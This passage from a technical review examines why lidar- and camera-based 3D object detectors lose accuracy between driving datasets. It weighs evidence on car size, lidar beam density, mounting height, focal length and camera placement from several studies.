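Statistical normalization calculates average car sizes from labelled boxes. If labellers drew boxes more loosely in one dataset, the correction would compensate for that too, and the improvement would look like an effect of car size. Wang and colleagues found that most of the boxes fit the points tightly, and argued that the cars themselves must differ in size.

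Car sales data can help check whether the difference in box sizes between Waymo and KITTI reflects a difference in the cars themselves. The average Waymo box is 26 cm taller, 91 cm longer and 49 cm wider than the average KITTI box. The average car sold in the United States is 26 cm taller, 75 cm longer and only 14 cm wider than the average car sold in Germany. The box and sales differences agree fairly well for height and length, but not for width. KITTI's boxes are 17 cm narrower than the average German car, and Waymo's are 18 cm wider than the average American one.

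When Wang and colleagues repeated statistical normalization with the sales averages, the KITTI-trained detector scored 22.9 on Waymo's data instead of 49.4. The share of the gap recovered fell from 67% to 19% on Waymo, and to between 31% and 44% on the other three datasets.

The sales figures are an imperfect measure of the cars in the recordings, because KITTI dates from 2011, when cars may have been narrower, and Waymo's single vehicle class includes trucks. Even so, a developer who knew only what cars people buy in the two countries would have recovered a fifth of the accuracy lost between KITTI and Waymo's data. The rest of the effect that the paper attributes to car size requires knowing the size of the boxes in the target dataset, whatever the reason for their size.

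### Retests with newer detectors

Newer detectors have the same problem as the two older ones that Wang and colleagues tested. In *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with three other detectors, including TransFusion, which uses a transformer to predict boxes. On KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, the versions trained on Waymo scored between 17.3 and 26.9, and those trained on KITTI scored between 59.6 and 70.5.

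Zhang, Lee and colleagues then scored each dimension of the boxes separately, with a threshold of 0.85. For the Waymo-trained PV-RCNN, the strongest of the three detectors on its home data, AP on KITTI was 73.2 for height, 54.2 for length and 13.3 for width. The KITTI-trained version scored above 75 on all three dimensions. The Waymo-trained detector therefore does worst on width, even though a lidar often has a clear view of the front or back of a car. Width is also the dimension in which the two datasets' boxes differ far more than the cars on sale do, so it is harder to attribute the whole failure to differences between the cars.

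*An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to change the predicted size. Many detectors start from an *anchor*, a template box of fixed size, and predict how to adjust it to each car. Eskandar and colleagues changed only the anchor at test time, without retraining the detector. For SECOND, a widely used detector, this raised car AP from 16.4 to 66.8 when the detector was trained on Waymo's data and tested on KITTI. All seven anchor-based detectors in the comparison gained at least 30 points.

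In one search for the best anchor, width mattered most, with a narrower anchor adding 40 points to the score. SECOND began with an anchor 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.56 high, close to the average KITTI car, and scored 11.1. The detector had learned from Waymo's data to enlarge this anchor, and it did the same for German cars. Shortening the anchor to 3.6 metres raised the score to 24.6. Narrowing it to 1.3 metres then raised the score to 65.0, and lowering it to 1.5 metres raised the score to 68.2.

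This is strong evidence that a detector trained on American cars can still find German ones, and that its main error is in their size. But it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Eskandar and colleagues chose each anchor by its score on labelled target data, so the search could have offset other errors as well. The cars in Waymo's data are slightly larger than those in nuScenes, so a pure correction for size would have enlarged the anchor. Instead, the best anchor for the move from nuScenes to Waymo was smaller than the training anchor.

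Average car sizes in Waymo's data and nuScenes differ by less than 8% in every dimension. When SECOND was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, the best anchor raised its score only from 18.7 to 21.3, compared with 30.3 for a SECOND trained on nuScenes. Resizing cars at random during training gave a similar contrast, raising SECOND from 16.4 to 41.9 on KITTI but lowering it from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes. It also lowered the score on Waymo's own data by 8 points. *GBlobs* (2025), which proposes a new way to encode lidar points, attributes poor cross-dataset scores to differences in beams and vertical field of view. That seems to explain the result on nuScenes better than car size does.

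The result also applies mostly to cars. When Eskandar and colleagues trained SECOND on three classes at once and tuned the anchors for KITTI, detection scores rose by 56 points for cars, 5 for pedestrians and 3 for cyclists. Wang and colleagues had expected a size correction to help little with pedestrians, whose average height varies only from 1.75 to 1.84 metres across their datasets.

The 2020 finding holds for newer detectors on the transfers where it was strongest, between small German bounding boxes and large American ones, but it doesn't explain in general why lidar detectors lose accuracy in a new place.

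### Scoring the near side of a car

In *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) question whether a wrong size should count so heavily. They argue that a vehicle avoids collisions by knowing where the near surfaces of other cars are, and that in a new city a detector is largely guessing where the far side is. They propose dividing the BEV IoU by 1 + *G*, where *G* is the sum, in metres, of the distances between the nearest corner and two near sides of the predicted box and the true ones.

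A box the size of the average German car, placed anywhere inside the outline of the average American car, has a BEV IoU of 0.79. If the box is flush with the two near sides, *G* is zero and the score stays at 0.79. If it is flush with the two far sides, the near end is off by 75 centimetres, the near flank by 14 and the nearest corner by 76, so *G* is 1.65 and the score falls to 0.30. A planner using the second box would overestimate its clearance by 75 centimetres, an error that ordinary AP would not reflect.

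Zhang, Wu and colleagues also built a refinement stage that learns to place the near surfaces without changing the predicted size. They report that it improves ordinary BEV and 3D scores as well. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) extends the idea with a detector that predicts a car's nearest corner instead of its centre. The paper still lists overfitting to the training data as a core problem in moving both anchor-based and anchor-free detectors between datasets.

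## Experiments that change only the lidar

On average, correcting for car size did not help detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another with similar cars, such as Waymo's dataset and nuScenes. Those datasets use different lidars, but their cities and labels also differ. Several research groups have therefore kept the scene the same and changed only the lidar, by mounting two types of lidar on one vehicle, simulating different lidars in one scene, or deleting beams from real scans.

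### How many points fall on a car

A rotating lidar sweeps its beams around the vehicle, and each beam that crosses an object leaves a row of points on it. The number of rows depends on the beam spacing and the vertical angle the object fills. A car 1.5 metres tall and 40 metres away fills arctan(1.5 / 40) ≈ 2.1 degrees. If 64 beams evenly cover 28 degrees, they are 28 / 63 ≈ 0.44 degrees apart, and about five of them hit the car. The data sheet for Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*, a lidar of the type used for KITTI, lists 64 beams over 26.9 degrees, which also gives about five.

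The data sheet for Velodyne's 32-beam *HDL-32E* (2018) lists a vertical field of view from 10.67 degrees above the horizontal to 30.67 degrees below it, with beams 1.33 degrees apart. Only one or two of these beams hit the same car. The HDL-32E has half as many beams as the 64-beam lidar, but it puts about a third as many rows of points on the car because it also spreads its beams over a wider angle.

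The number of points in each row depends on the horizontal spacing, which the same data sheet gives as 0.1 to 0.4 degrees. The rear of a car 1.8 metres wide spans 2.6 degrees at 40 metres, so a spacing of 0.2 degrees puts about 13 points in each row. The car then gets roughly 60 points from the 64-beam lidar and roughly 20 from the 32-beam one. Doubling the distance roughly halves the car's angular width and height, which leaves about a quarter of the points.

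These calculations assume that the beams are evenly spaced. Velodyne's *Ultra Puck* (2019) data sheet describes another 32-beam lidar, the VLP-32C, whose beams are spread unevenly over 40 degrees and are 0.33 degrees apart where they are densest. Six or seven beams from that densest part would hit the car, more than from the evenly spaced 64-beam lidar.

*MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares four lidars mounted in turn beside a road. It defines an object's *effective beam count* as the number of beams within the object's vertical angle. The 80-beam lidar concentrates its beams just below the horizontal, so a car's count is 43 at 20 metres and 10 at 80 metres. If the beams were evenly spaced over the same vertical range, the counts would be 14 and 4. The 128-beam lidar put almost exactly as many points on a car as the 80-beam one, because both have 77 beams below the horizontal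 and the extra beams point above it.

Mounting height determines which beams hit the car. From a lidar 2 metres above the road, the car at 40 metres lies between 0.7 and 2.9 degrees below the horizontal. From 3 metres up, it lies between 2.1 and 4.3 degrees below. It fills almost the same angle in both cases, so at this distance height has little effect on how many beams hit the car if the beams are evenly spaced, but it can have a large effect if they are not.

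### Two lidars on one roof

The most direct real-world test is a Bosch study, *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (Richter, Faion and colleagues, 2022). One car recorded with two types of lidar at once, the 64-beam Hesai Pandar64P and the 32-beam VLP-32C, mounted alternately on its roof so that each type covered the full 360 degrees. The car drove 7,800 kilometres through 33 cities in 6 European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather. The experiment used about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled boxes.

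Richter and colleagues trained one detector, based on PIXOR, on each type of lidar and tested both versions on both types. They started every training run from the same initial weights, and they published only relative AP:

- The detector trained on high-resolution data scored 25% higher on the high-resolution lidar than on the low-resolution one.
- The detector trained on low-resolution data also scored higher on the high-resolution lidar, by 11%.
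- On the high-resolution lidar, training on matching data gave a score 7% higher than training on the other lidar's data.
- On the low-resolution lidar, training on matching data gave a score 6% higher.

Setting the lowest score to 100 puts these figures on one scale. The last column gives the average number of points an object needed for the detector to find half of such objects, a recall of 0.5.

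| Trained on | Tested on | AP, lowest = 100 | Points for a recall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | High resolution | 125 | 62 |
| Low resolution | High resolution | about 117 | 72 |
| Low resolution | Low resolution | 106 | 70 |
| High resolution | Low resolution | 100 | 98 |

Richter and colleagues distinguish an *inference gap*, which appears when one trained detector runs on two lidars, from a *training gap*, which appears when two detectors with different training data run on the same lidar. The training gap is the transfer gap, expressed as a ratio. When the detector trained on high-resolution data runs on the low-resolution lidar, its score falls from 125 to 100. A detector trained for that lidar reaches 106, so retraining recovers 6 of the 25 lost units, and the other 19 are lost because the lidar supplies less information.

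The training gap was about the same everywhere around the car, but the inference gap was largest in two diagonally opposite areas. Because the lidars alternated on the roof, objects in those areas received many more high-resolution points than low-resolution ones. Extra points at test time therefore helped both detectors, but extra points during training didn't help a detector that then ran on the sparser lidar.

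To reach a recall of 0.5, the detector trained on high-resolution data needed 62 points per object on the high-resolution lidar and 98 on the low-resolution one, so it had learned something about how the points are arranged as well as how many there are. The detector trained on low-resolution data needed about the same number on both, 70 and 72. It still scored 11% higher on the high-resolution lidar because objects there had more points.

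A training gap of 6% or 7% is small, and Richter and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so its exact size is uncertain. The lidars also differ less than their beam counts suggest, because the VLP-32C's densest beams are 0.33 degrees apart.

### The same scene under several simulated lidars

Simulation allows larger changes to the lidar. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, placed computer models of cars, trucks, pedestrians and riders in detailed scans of real streets, then calculated where the beams of six different lidars would land. All six lidars sit 2 metres above the road and scan the same scenes, with identical objects and labels. Each lidar has 7,000 training frames and 7,000 test frames. The table gives the mAP of CenterPoint on four of the lidars.

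| Trained on | 64 beams | 40 beams (ONCE) | 32 beams | 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 40 beams (ONCE) | 77.5 | 77.2 | 42.1 | 29.3 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

The detector trained on 64 beams loses 36.1 points when tested on the 32-beam lidar. As in the Bosch experiment, most of the drop (21.1 points) remains even for a detector trained on the sparser lidar. The other 15.1 points are the transfer gap. This gap is much larger in relative terms than the one Richter and colleagues measured, probably because the simulated 32-beam lidar resembles the HDL-32E, whose beams are widely spaced, more than the VLP-32C.

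Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on a sparse lidar do about as well on a dense one, while the reverse fails, but their results only partly support this. The 32-beam detector scores only 5.7 points lower on 64 beams than on its own lidar. However, it scores 26.8 points below a detector trained on 64 beams, which scores 78.0, and this gap is larger than the one in the other direction. The sparse-trained detector makes little use of the extra lidar returns. The 16-beam detector contradicts the conclusion even by the first comparison, falling from 47.6 to 17.4.

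The 40-beam lidar from ONCE and the 64-beam lidar are nearly interchangeable, which Fang and colleagues attribute to their similar distributions of vertical angles. This similarity may also help explain why the average car has more points in ONCE than in KITTI, a difference Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute to dense traffic.

In *S2S-Net*, Teufel, Gamerdinger and Bringmann (2025) found an even clearer case of beam count being misleading. Their simulated vehicles carry a 64-beam lidar and a 32-beam VLP32. When they trained and tested a detector on each lidar alone, it scored 34.2 AP at detecting cars with the 64-beam lidar and 38.3 with the VLP32. They don't explain the difference. The VLP32's uneven beam spacing or longer range could account for it, since the test counted cars up to 140 metres away.

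Fang and colleagues also tried deleting beams from the 64-beam training scans to match the target lidar. This raised the PV-RCNN detector's score on 32-beam scans from 39.9 to 52.3, compared with 53.5 when it was trained on 32-beam scans. On 16-beam scans, the score rose from 27.5 to 44.9, compared with 46.3 when it was trained on 16-beam scans. Deleting beams therefore closed just over 90% of the transfer gap in both cases. Statistical normalization, Wang and colleagues' correction for car size, changed nothing, as expected, because the cars were identical.

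The correction would probably be less complete on real data, because simulated lidars leave out some of the noise and missing returns of real ones, and because the training and target scans here came from the same scenes.

### Deleting beams from real scans

In *LiDAR Distillation*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2022) deleted beams from KITTI's real scans, which kept the cars, streets, labels and most of the sensor noise the same. They trained the detector PointPillars on complete 64-beam scans and tested it on thinned ones. For the target-trained score, they instead trained it on scans thinned the same way as the test data. The figures are 3D AP for cars of moderate difficulty.

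| Test scans | Trained on complete scans | Trained on thinned scans | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.91 | 67.01 | 1.10 |
| 32 beams, half the points in each | 57.77 | 63.02 | 5.25 |
| 16 beams | 47.48 | 57.75 | 10.27 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.75 | 51.24 | 12.49 |

Halving the number of beams caused almost no transfer gap, but the gap grew quickly with further thinning. The experiments in the second and third rows of the table both kept about a quarter of the original points, yet the gap was twice as large when whole beams were removed. The detector seems to depend on the number of rows of points on a car as well as on the total number of points.

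Adding points to the sparse scans worked less well than removing points from the dense ones. When Wei and colleagues filled in the missing rows of the 32-beam scans by interpolation, the score fell from 65.9 to 54.6. When they instead used a neural network that increases resolution, it fell only to 62.6.

### Matching the lidar between two datasets

Wei and colleagues then applied the method to a move between datasets. To compare lidars with different vertical angles, they calculate an *equivalent beam count*, the number of beams the target lidar would have if it covered only the source lidar's vertical angle at its own density:

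equivalent beams = target beams × (source angle / target angle)

The nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over a vertical field of view of 40 degrees, which is equivalent to 16 beams over the 20 degrees that Waymo's main lidar covers with 64. Each nuScenes beam also has about half as many points, 1,084 on average against 2,258. A car in nuScenes therefore gets about an eighth as many points as a car at the same distance in Waymo's data.

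When Wei and colleagues trained a version of SECOND on complete Waymo scans, it scored 17.2 in 3D on nuScenes. The score rose to 20.7 when they thinned the Waymo scans to 32 beams, to 21.5 with 16 beams, and to 22.9 with 16 beams and half the points in each beam. The score on Waymo's own data fell from 54.0 to 40.0. Statistical normalization reached only 18.6 on nuScenes.

Part of the gain, between 2 and 4 points in the KITTI tests, comes from a second step in which the detector trained on thinned scans also learns to imitate one trained on denser scans. Wei and colleagues call point density the key factor among the many that differ between the two datasets. That is plausible for this pair, but the cities and labels also differed, and the experiment didn't measure their effects.

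Matching lidar density alone was not enough to adapt a detector between KITTI and nuScenes, whose cars also differ in size. PointPillars scored 1.1 without adaptation and 5.3 with statistical normalization. Adding ST3D, which retrains a detector on its own predictions, raised the score to 6.6, and adding density matching as well raised it to 9.3.

*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a different task, assigning a class to every lidar point. The networks took unchanged scans as input, but their training labels came from many scans merged together, which makes the labels depend less on one lidar's scan pattern. This improved results for transfer between nuScenes and Waymo's data by 7% to 8%, but slightly worsened them for transfer to or from KITTI. All of these tests change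 the place as well as the lidar.

### Mounting height

Cui and colleagues recorded a car with roadside lidars mounted at 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The height made almost no difference to the number of points on the car when it was far away, but the higher position generally gave far fewer points when it was close. On a curve that kept the car within about 25 metres, moving from the lower position to the higher one reduced the median count from the 80-beam lidar from 3,380 points to 537, although the count from a 32-beam lidar with evenly spaced beams rose from 254 to 332.

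The 80-beam lidar has 50 of its beams within 5 degrees below the horizontal. When the lidar is mounted 1.5 metres above the ground, a car 7.5 metres away extends up into this band. When it is mounted at 2.5 metres, the whole car is below the band, and the effective beam count falls from 72 to 7.

Height also changes the size of the area around the lidar that no beam reaches. The radius of this area is *h* / tan θ, where *h* is the lidar's height and θ is the angle of its lowest beam below the horizontal. Raising the 128-beam lidar increases the radius from 3.2 to 5.4 metres, but shortens the stretch of road hidden behind a car from 10.0 to 4.6 metres.

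The same geometry applies to a lidar on a vehicle, but its effect on detection is less certain because Cui and colleagues tested detectors only at 1.5 metres. Richter and colleagues found that recall falls most steeply below about 100 points, and a nearby car with 537 points is still far above that. But moving a lidar also changes the coordinates of everything around it. If a detector receives heights relative to the lidar, raising the lidar by a metre lowers the road and every car by a metre in its input. Triess and colleagues describe methods that compensate by shifting the training scans or using relative positions.

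Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, compared data from two real vehicles in the same region of Japan, labeled under one annotation policy. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam lidars around it. The bus has 40-beam and short-range 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners. On the bus data, CenterPoint scored 53.1 mAP after training on taxi data and 62.0 after training on bus data, a transfer gap of 8.9 points.

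The lidar models and their positions changed together, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of height. The mix of traffic may have differed too. The taxi-trained detector did worst on buses, with an AP of 36.4. But its AP on buses was only 49.7 even in the taxi data, and adding the bus recordings to its training raised that to 66.4, so the taxi data may have contained too few buses.

### The lidar's share of a move between cities

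With the place held fixed, CenterPoint's transfer gap was under 1 point between simulated 64-beam and 40-beam lidars, but about 61 points from 16 beams to 64. The loss depends mainly on how differently the two lidars cover objects, so a single average would be of little use to a developer.

Wei and colleagues measured that a car in KITTI gets about 60% as many lidar points as a car at the same distance in Waymo's data. The difference between Waymo's data and nuScenes is much larger. This is consistent with car size mattering more between KITTI and Waymo, and the lidar mattering more between Waymo and nuScenes.

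None of these experiments measures how much accuracy is lost because of the place. Richter and colleagues drove through 33 cities but pooled the recordings, so their results compare lidars across all the cities combined. Subtracting the loss caused by a change of lidar from the total loss between two datasets wouldn't isolate the effect of the place either, because the two can interact. On narrow streets, most cars are close enough for even a sparse lidar to put plenty of points on them. The same change of lidar could reduce accuracy much more in a city with wide, fast roads, where a detector has to find cars at greater distances.

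## Experiments that change only the camera

Unlike a lidar, a camera doesn't measure distance, so what a camera-based detector learns about distance depends on the camera that took the training images. Changing the camera can therefore shift the estimated position of every detected object, even if the street stays the same.

### Focal length and distance

An object of height *S* at distance *d* has a height in the image, in pixels, of

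*s* = *f* × *S* / *d*

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall and 40 metres away is 47 pixels tall if the focal length is 1,250 pixels, and 75 pixels tall if it is 2,000. With the first camera, a 75-pixel car is 25 metres away. A detector that learned distance from apparent size on that camera will therefore place the car at 25 metres when it runs on the second one. In general,

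predicted distance = true distance × (training focal length / test focal length)

The error grows in proportion to distance, so a car at 80 metres appears at 50. A detector trained at a focal length of 2,000 pixels and tested at 1,250 makes the opposite error, placing the car at 64 metres instead of 40. Focal lengths in real datasets differ by about this much. *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists about 1,260 pixels for nuScenes, 2,070 for Waymo's data and 707 for KITTI.

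The same formula also depends on the height of the car. If a detector relied on height alone and had learned from cars of average German height (1.49 metres), it would place an average American car (1.75 metres) at 34 metres when it was actually 40 metres away. A difference in car size can therefore make a camera-based detector misjudge a car's distance as well as the dimensions of its box.

### Camera height and pitch

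A detector can also estimate distance from the point where a car touches the road. If the road is flat and the camera is level at height *h*, this point appears *f* × *h* / *d* pixels below the horizon, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *d* is the distance to the car. With a focal length of 1,250 pixels and a camera 1.6 metres above the road, that is 50 pixels for a car 40 metres away. Lowering the camera to 1.1 metres reduces the offset to 34 pixels, and a detector that still uses a height of 1.6 metres will place the car at 58 metres. The car's apparent size hasn't changed, so the two cues conflict. A change of focal length scales both cues by the same factor, so they give the same wrong distance.

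Pitch has a larger effect on distant objects. Tilting the 1.6-metre-high camera down by one degree moves the image up by about 22 pixels, which makes the car at 40 metres seem to touch the road 71 metres away. Tilting it up by one degree makes the car seem 28 metres away. For a car 10 metres away, the downward tilt causes an error of only 1.3 metres.

Detectors differ in how much they rely on an object's position in the image. Zheng and colleagues tested two detectors on Waymo images cropped at different heights, which changes an object's row in the image but not its size. DETR3D starts from candidate points in 3D space and looks up the part of the image where each would appear. It scored between 56.9 and 59.7 mAP on the cropped images and 57.7 on the originals. BEVDet estimates a depth for each part of the image. Its score fell from 39.0 on the originals to between 20.8 and 36.4 on the cropped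 images.

Moving a camera forward also makes objects look larger, because they are closer. When Zheng and colleagues simulated random shifts of up to 2 metres along the length of the car, DETR3D's score on nuScenes fell from 36.3 to 27.9. Sideways shifts lowered it only to 34.7.

### The same images at different focal lengths

Enlarging an image increases its focal length in pixels by the same factor, so researchers can change the focal length of existing recordings. Zheng and colleagues trained DETR3D on Waymo images with a focal length of 2,070 pixels and tested it on digitally zoomed images from Waymo and Argoverse 2, a later dataset from six American cities. The table gives mAP.

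| Focal length at test (pixels) | Waymo | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,780 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| 2,070 | 57.7 | 37.8 |
| 2,400 | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| 2,700 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Shortening the focal length by 14% lowered the detector's score by 45 points on Waymo's own scenes, although the metric allows some error in distance. By the formula above, the detector would place a car 40 metres away at 46.5 metres. A detector trained and tested at 3,100 pixels scored 62.6, so the longer focal lengths don't make the images harder by themselves.

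DETR3D uses the camera's true focal length to find where each candidate point appears in the image. It therefore located the right parts of the image, but the cars there appeared larger or smaller than those in its training images. Correct camera parameters are not enough to keep a detector accurate on a new camera if it was trained on images from only one.

### An SUV and a subcompact in the same scene

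*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Mercedes-Benz team, reports the most complete test of camera position. Its dataset, CamShift, comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two sets of six cameras on one vehicle record each scene at the same moment. One set has the camera positions of an SUV. The other imitates a subcompact, with cameras 50 centimetres lower, 90 centimetres closer together from front to rear and 20 centimetres closer from left to right. The intrinsics, traffic, weather and labels are the same for both sets.

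Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on each set, using 700 scenes from nine simulated towns, and tested them on 150 scenes from two other towns. The table gives mAP on the subcompact's images, then the transfer gap in each direction.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Gap, SUV to subcompact | Gap, subcompact to SUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
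| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 | 18.6 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 19.6 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 39.2 |

The average gap over both directions is 19.6 points. The subcompact's view is slightly harder because more cars are hidden behind others from a low camera, but detectors trained and tested on it score only about 3.5 points lower than those trained and tested on the SUV's view. Most of the loss comes from training on the other set of cameras. The SUV-trained detectors also located the objects they found less accurately, with the average position error rising by 34 centimetres.

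BEVFormer lost the least accuracy, both in its full version and in BEVFormer-S, which uses images from a single moment instead of a sequence. It divides the area around the car into a fixed grid seen from above. For each cell, it uses the camera parameters to project points at known 3D positions into the images, then collects visual features around the projected points. Moving a camera changes where the points appear in its images but not the cell's position in the grid.

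The other designs leave more of the geometry to the network. BEVDet estimates depth from the image and projects features outward, so a wrong depth puts them in the wrong cell. DETR3D also projects points back into the images, but the network then updates their positions in several steps, and Embacher and colleagues think these updates adapt to the training cameras. PETR adds 3D position information to the image features, which seems to tie it even more closely to one set of cameras.

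This explanation is plausible, but Embacher and colleagues didn't test it by changing one part of a detector at a time. BEVFormer also received larger images than BEVDet, PETR and StreamPETR. CamShift keeps the focal length constant, so it doesn't test whether BEVFormer would stay accurate with a new lens. DETR3D kept about two thirds of its score in CamShift but almost none of it when Zheng and colleagues changed the focal length substantially.

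### Re-rendering the training images

Embacher and colleagues also tried to convert the SUV recordings into subcompact recordings. They trained a separate neural network to represent each scene in 3D, which took about an hour and a half per scene, and used it to render the view from the subcompact's lower cameras. They then trained the detectors on the rendered images and tested them on the subcompact's original images.

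This reduced the average gap from 18.5 points to 7.8. StreamPETR gained 27.5 points, PETR 20.2 and DETR3D 13.4, while the two BEVFormer versions gained less than 2 and BEVDet gained 0.1. BEVDet's problem seems to be the quality of the rendered images. When Embacher and colleagues re-rendered the SUV images from their original positions, BEVDet trained on them scored 24.6 on the real SUV images, compared with 44.2 after training on the originals. Re-rendering still cut BEVDet's position error on the subcompact from 1.05 to 0.77 metres, so it corrected some of the geometry.

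### When a model receives the camera's position

In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) tested two models that mark where vehicles are on a map seen from above, and scored them by the IoU between the marked and true areas. In the CARLA simulator, they varied the pitch and yaw of a front camera by up to 20 degrees and raised it by up to 76 centimetres. Both models lost accuracy even with small changes, though height had relatively little effect on Lift-Splat-Shoot, which sums features over each vertical column of space.

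The other model, Cross View Transformers, takes the camera's position and angle as input. In the simulated training data these values never varied, and the model learned to ignore them. Klinghoffer and colleagues then trained it on 30,000 real images, whose recorded camera positions contained small calibration errors, and tested it in a more realistic simulator. This time the model used the values, and it performed poorly when they were unlike those in its training data.

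| Change to the camera | IoU with true position as input | IoU with training position as input | IoU after training on re-rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.170 | – |
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 |
| Moved 1.5 m lengthwise | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 |
| 0.2 m higher | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 m higher | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 |

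Raising the camera by 20 centimetres nearly halved the score. But when Klinghoffer and colleagues gave the model the camera's original position instead of its new one, the drop disappeared, even for a camera 80 centimetres higher. Most of the damage from the height change therefore came from the unfamiliar position values rather than the unfamiliar images. With a pitch change of −10 degrees, however, the old values restored less than half of the original score.

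Training on images re-rendered from the new viewpoint brought every score close to or above the original one. These results are slightly optimistic, because Klinghoffer and colleagues tried three proportions of re-rendered images for each viewpoint and reported the best.

### What simulation leaves out

Calibration error is the clearest omission, since it changed whether Cross View Transformers used the camera's position at all. Simulated cars are also more predictable than real ones. CamShift uses all of CARLA's vehicle models, apparently in both training and test scenes, so a car's size in the image indicates its distance more reliably than it would in a city with unfamiliar cars.

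A real change of camera often includes a new lens, image sensor and image processing, while CamShift changes only the camera positions. Positions may also vary more in practice. Pineiro Monteagudo notes in a doctoral thesis that cameras in data from Verizon Connect, a fleet-management company, vary more in mounting and viewpoint than those in standard research datasets.

### Aligning the cameras of real datasets

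Zheng and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a detector regains between real datasets when they correct for camera differences. They enlarged all images to match Waymo's focal length, adjusted how DETR3D samples the image to account for the camera's forward position, and moved each dataset's coordinate origin. The last step matters because the origins differ. Waymo's is on the ground, for example, while the original KITTI labels use a lidar 1.73 metres above it.

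The table gives average mAP on the five datasets that each detector wasn't trained on. The last column is the average score of detectors trained on those five, also with everything aligned.

| Trained on | Direct transfer | Focal length aligned | Everything aligned | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.7 | 23.0 | 30.2 | 43.7 |
| Waymo | 1.8 | 16.3 | 26.0 | 40.8 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 24.5 | 42.7 |
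| KITTI-360 | 0.7 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 45.0 |
| Lyft | 0.2 | 3.5 | 17.4 | 42.9 |
| KITTI | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 46.5 |

Before alignment, detectors trained on the target averaged 38.5, so the mean transfer gap was about 37 points. Alignment reduced the gap by 39%, to about 23 points. The reduction was 65% for the detector trained on nuScenes but only 3% for the one trained on KITTI. KITTI has far fewer training images than the other datasets, and removing the conflict between cameras can't make up for that.

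The best evidence that the camera caused the initial failure comes from KITTI and KITTI-360, two datasets from the same German city. Without alignment, a detector trained on KITTI-360 scored 3.2 on KITTI. Resizing the images raised the score to 34.6, higher than the 31.0 scored by a detector trained on resized KITTI images. Because resizing eliminated the loss, the location can't explain it.

The corrections depend on one another, so their effects can't be added. For the Waymo-trained detector, adjusting the sampling and the coordinates without aligning focal length lowered the average from 1.8 to 0.7. Once focal length was aligned, moving the origin alone raised the average from 16.3 to 26.4. But Zheng and colleagues chose the origins by searching for the best scores, so moving them may also have compensated for other differences. Placing every origin at ground level instead made no significant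 difference.

Aligning focal length corrected the distance of BEVDet's predicted boxes but left them at the wrong height. The version trained on nuScenes averaged 2.2 mAP on the other datasets, but 13.0 when scored without height.

More data didn't help until the cameras were aligned. A DETR3D detector trained on all five other datasets scored 3.3 on Waymo's data without alignment and 45.2 with it. An aligned detector trained on Waymo's own data scored 57.6.

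Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, corrected for focal length inside the detector. Their method, DG-BEV, trains the network to predict the distance an object would have if the image came from a camera with a fixed reference focal length *f*₀:

*d*\* = *d* × *f*₀ / *f*

The detector then multiplies this prediction by *f* / *f*₀ to get the real distance. In the earlier example, the network still predicts 25 metres, and multiplying by 2,000 / 1,250 gives the correct distance of 40 metres.

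This step alone raised the score of BEVDepth, a detector related to BEVDet, from 4.0 to 27.2 mAP when it was trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo's data. A detector trained on Waymo's data scored 55.2, so the correction closed about 45% of the gap. Randomly varying the camera angles during training added another 2.5 points. Lyft's cameras are more like those of nuScenes. On Lyft's data, the nuScenes-trained detector scored 11.2 with direct transfer and 28.7 with the full method, still far below the 60.2 of a detector trained on Lyft's data. The remaining gaps reflect, among other things, differences in place, labelling and the number of training images, as well as whatever the camera corrections missed.

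### Cameras compared with lidars

None of these studies tested a camera and a lidar under the same change of rig. The two sensors can be compared roughly across datasets, using each directly transferred detector's score as a share of the score of a detector trained on the target data. The lidar figures come from the PointRCNN tests in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, and the camera figures from Wang, Zhao and colleagues.

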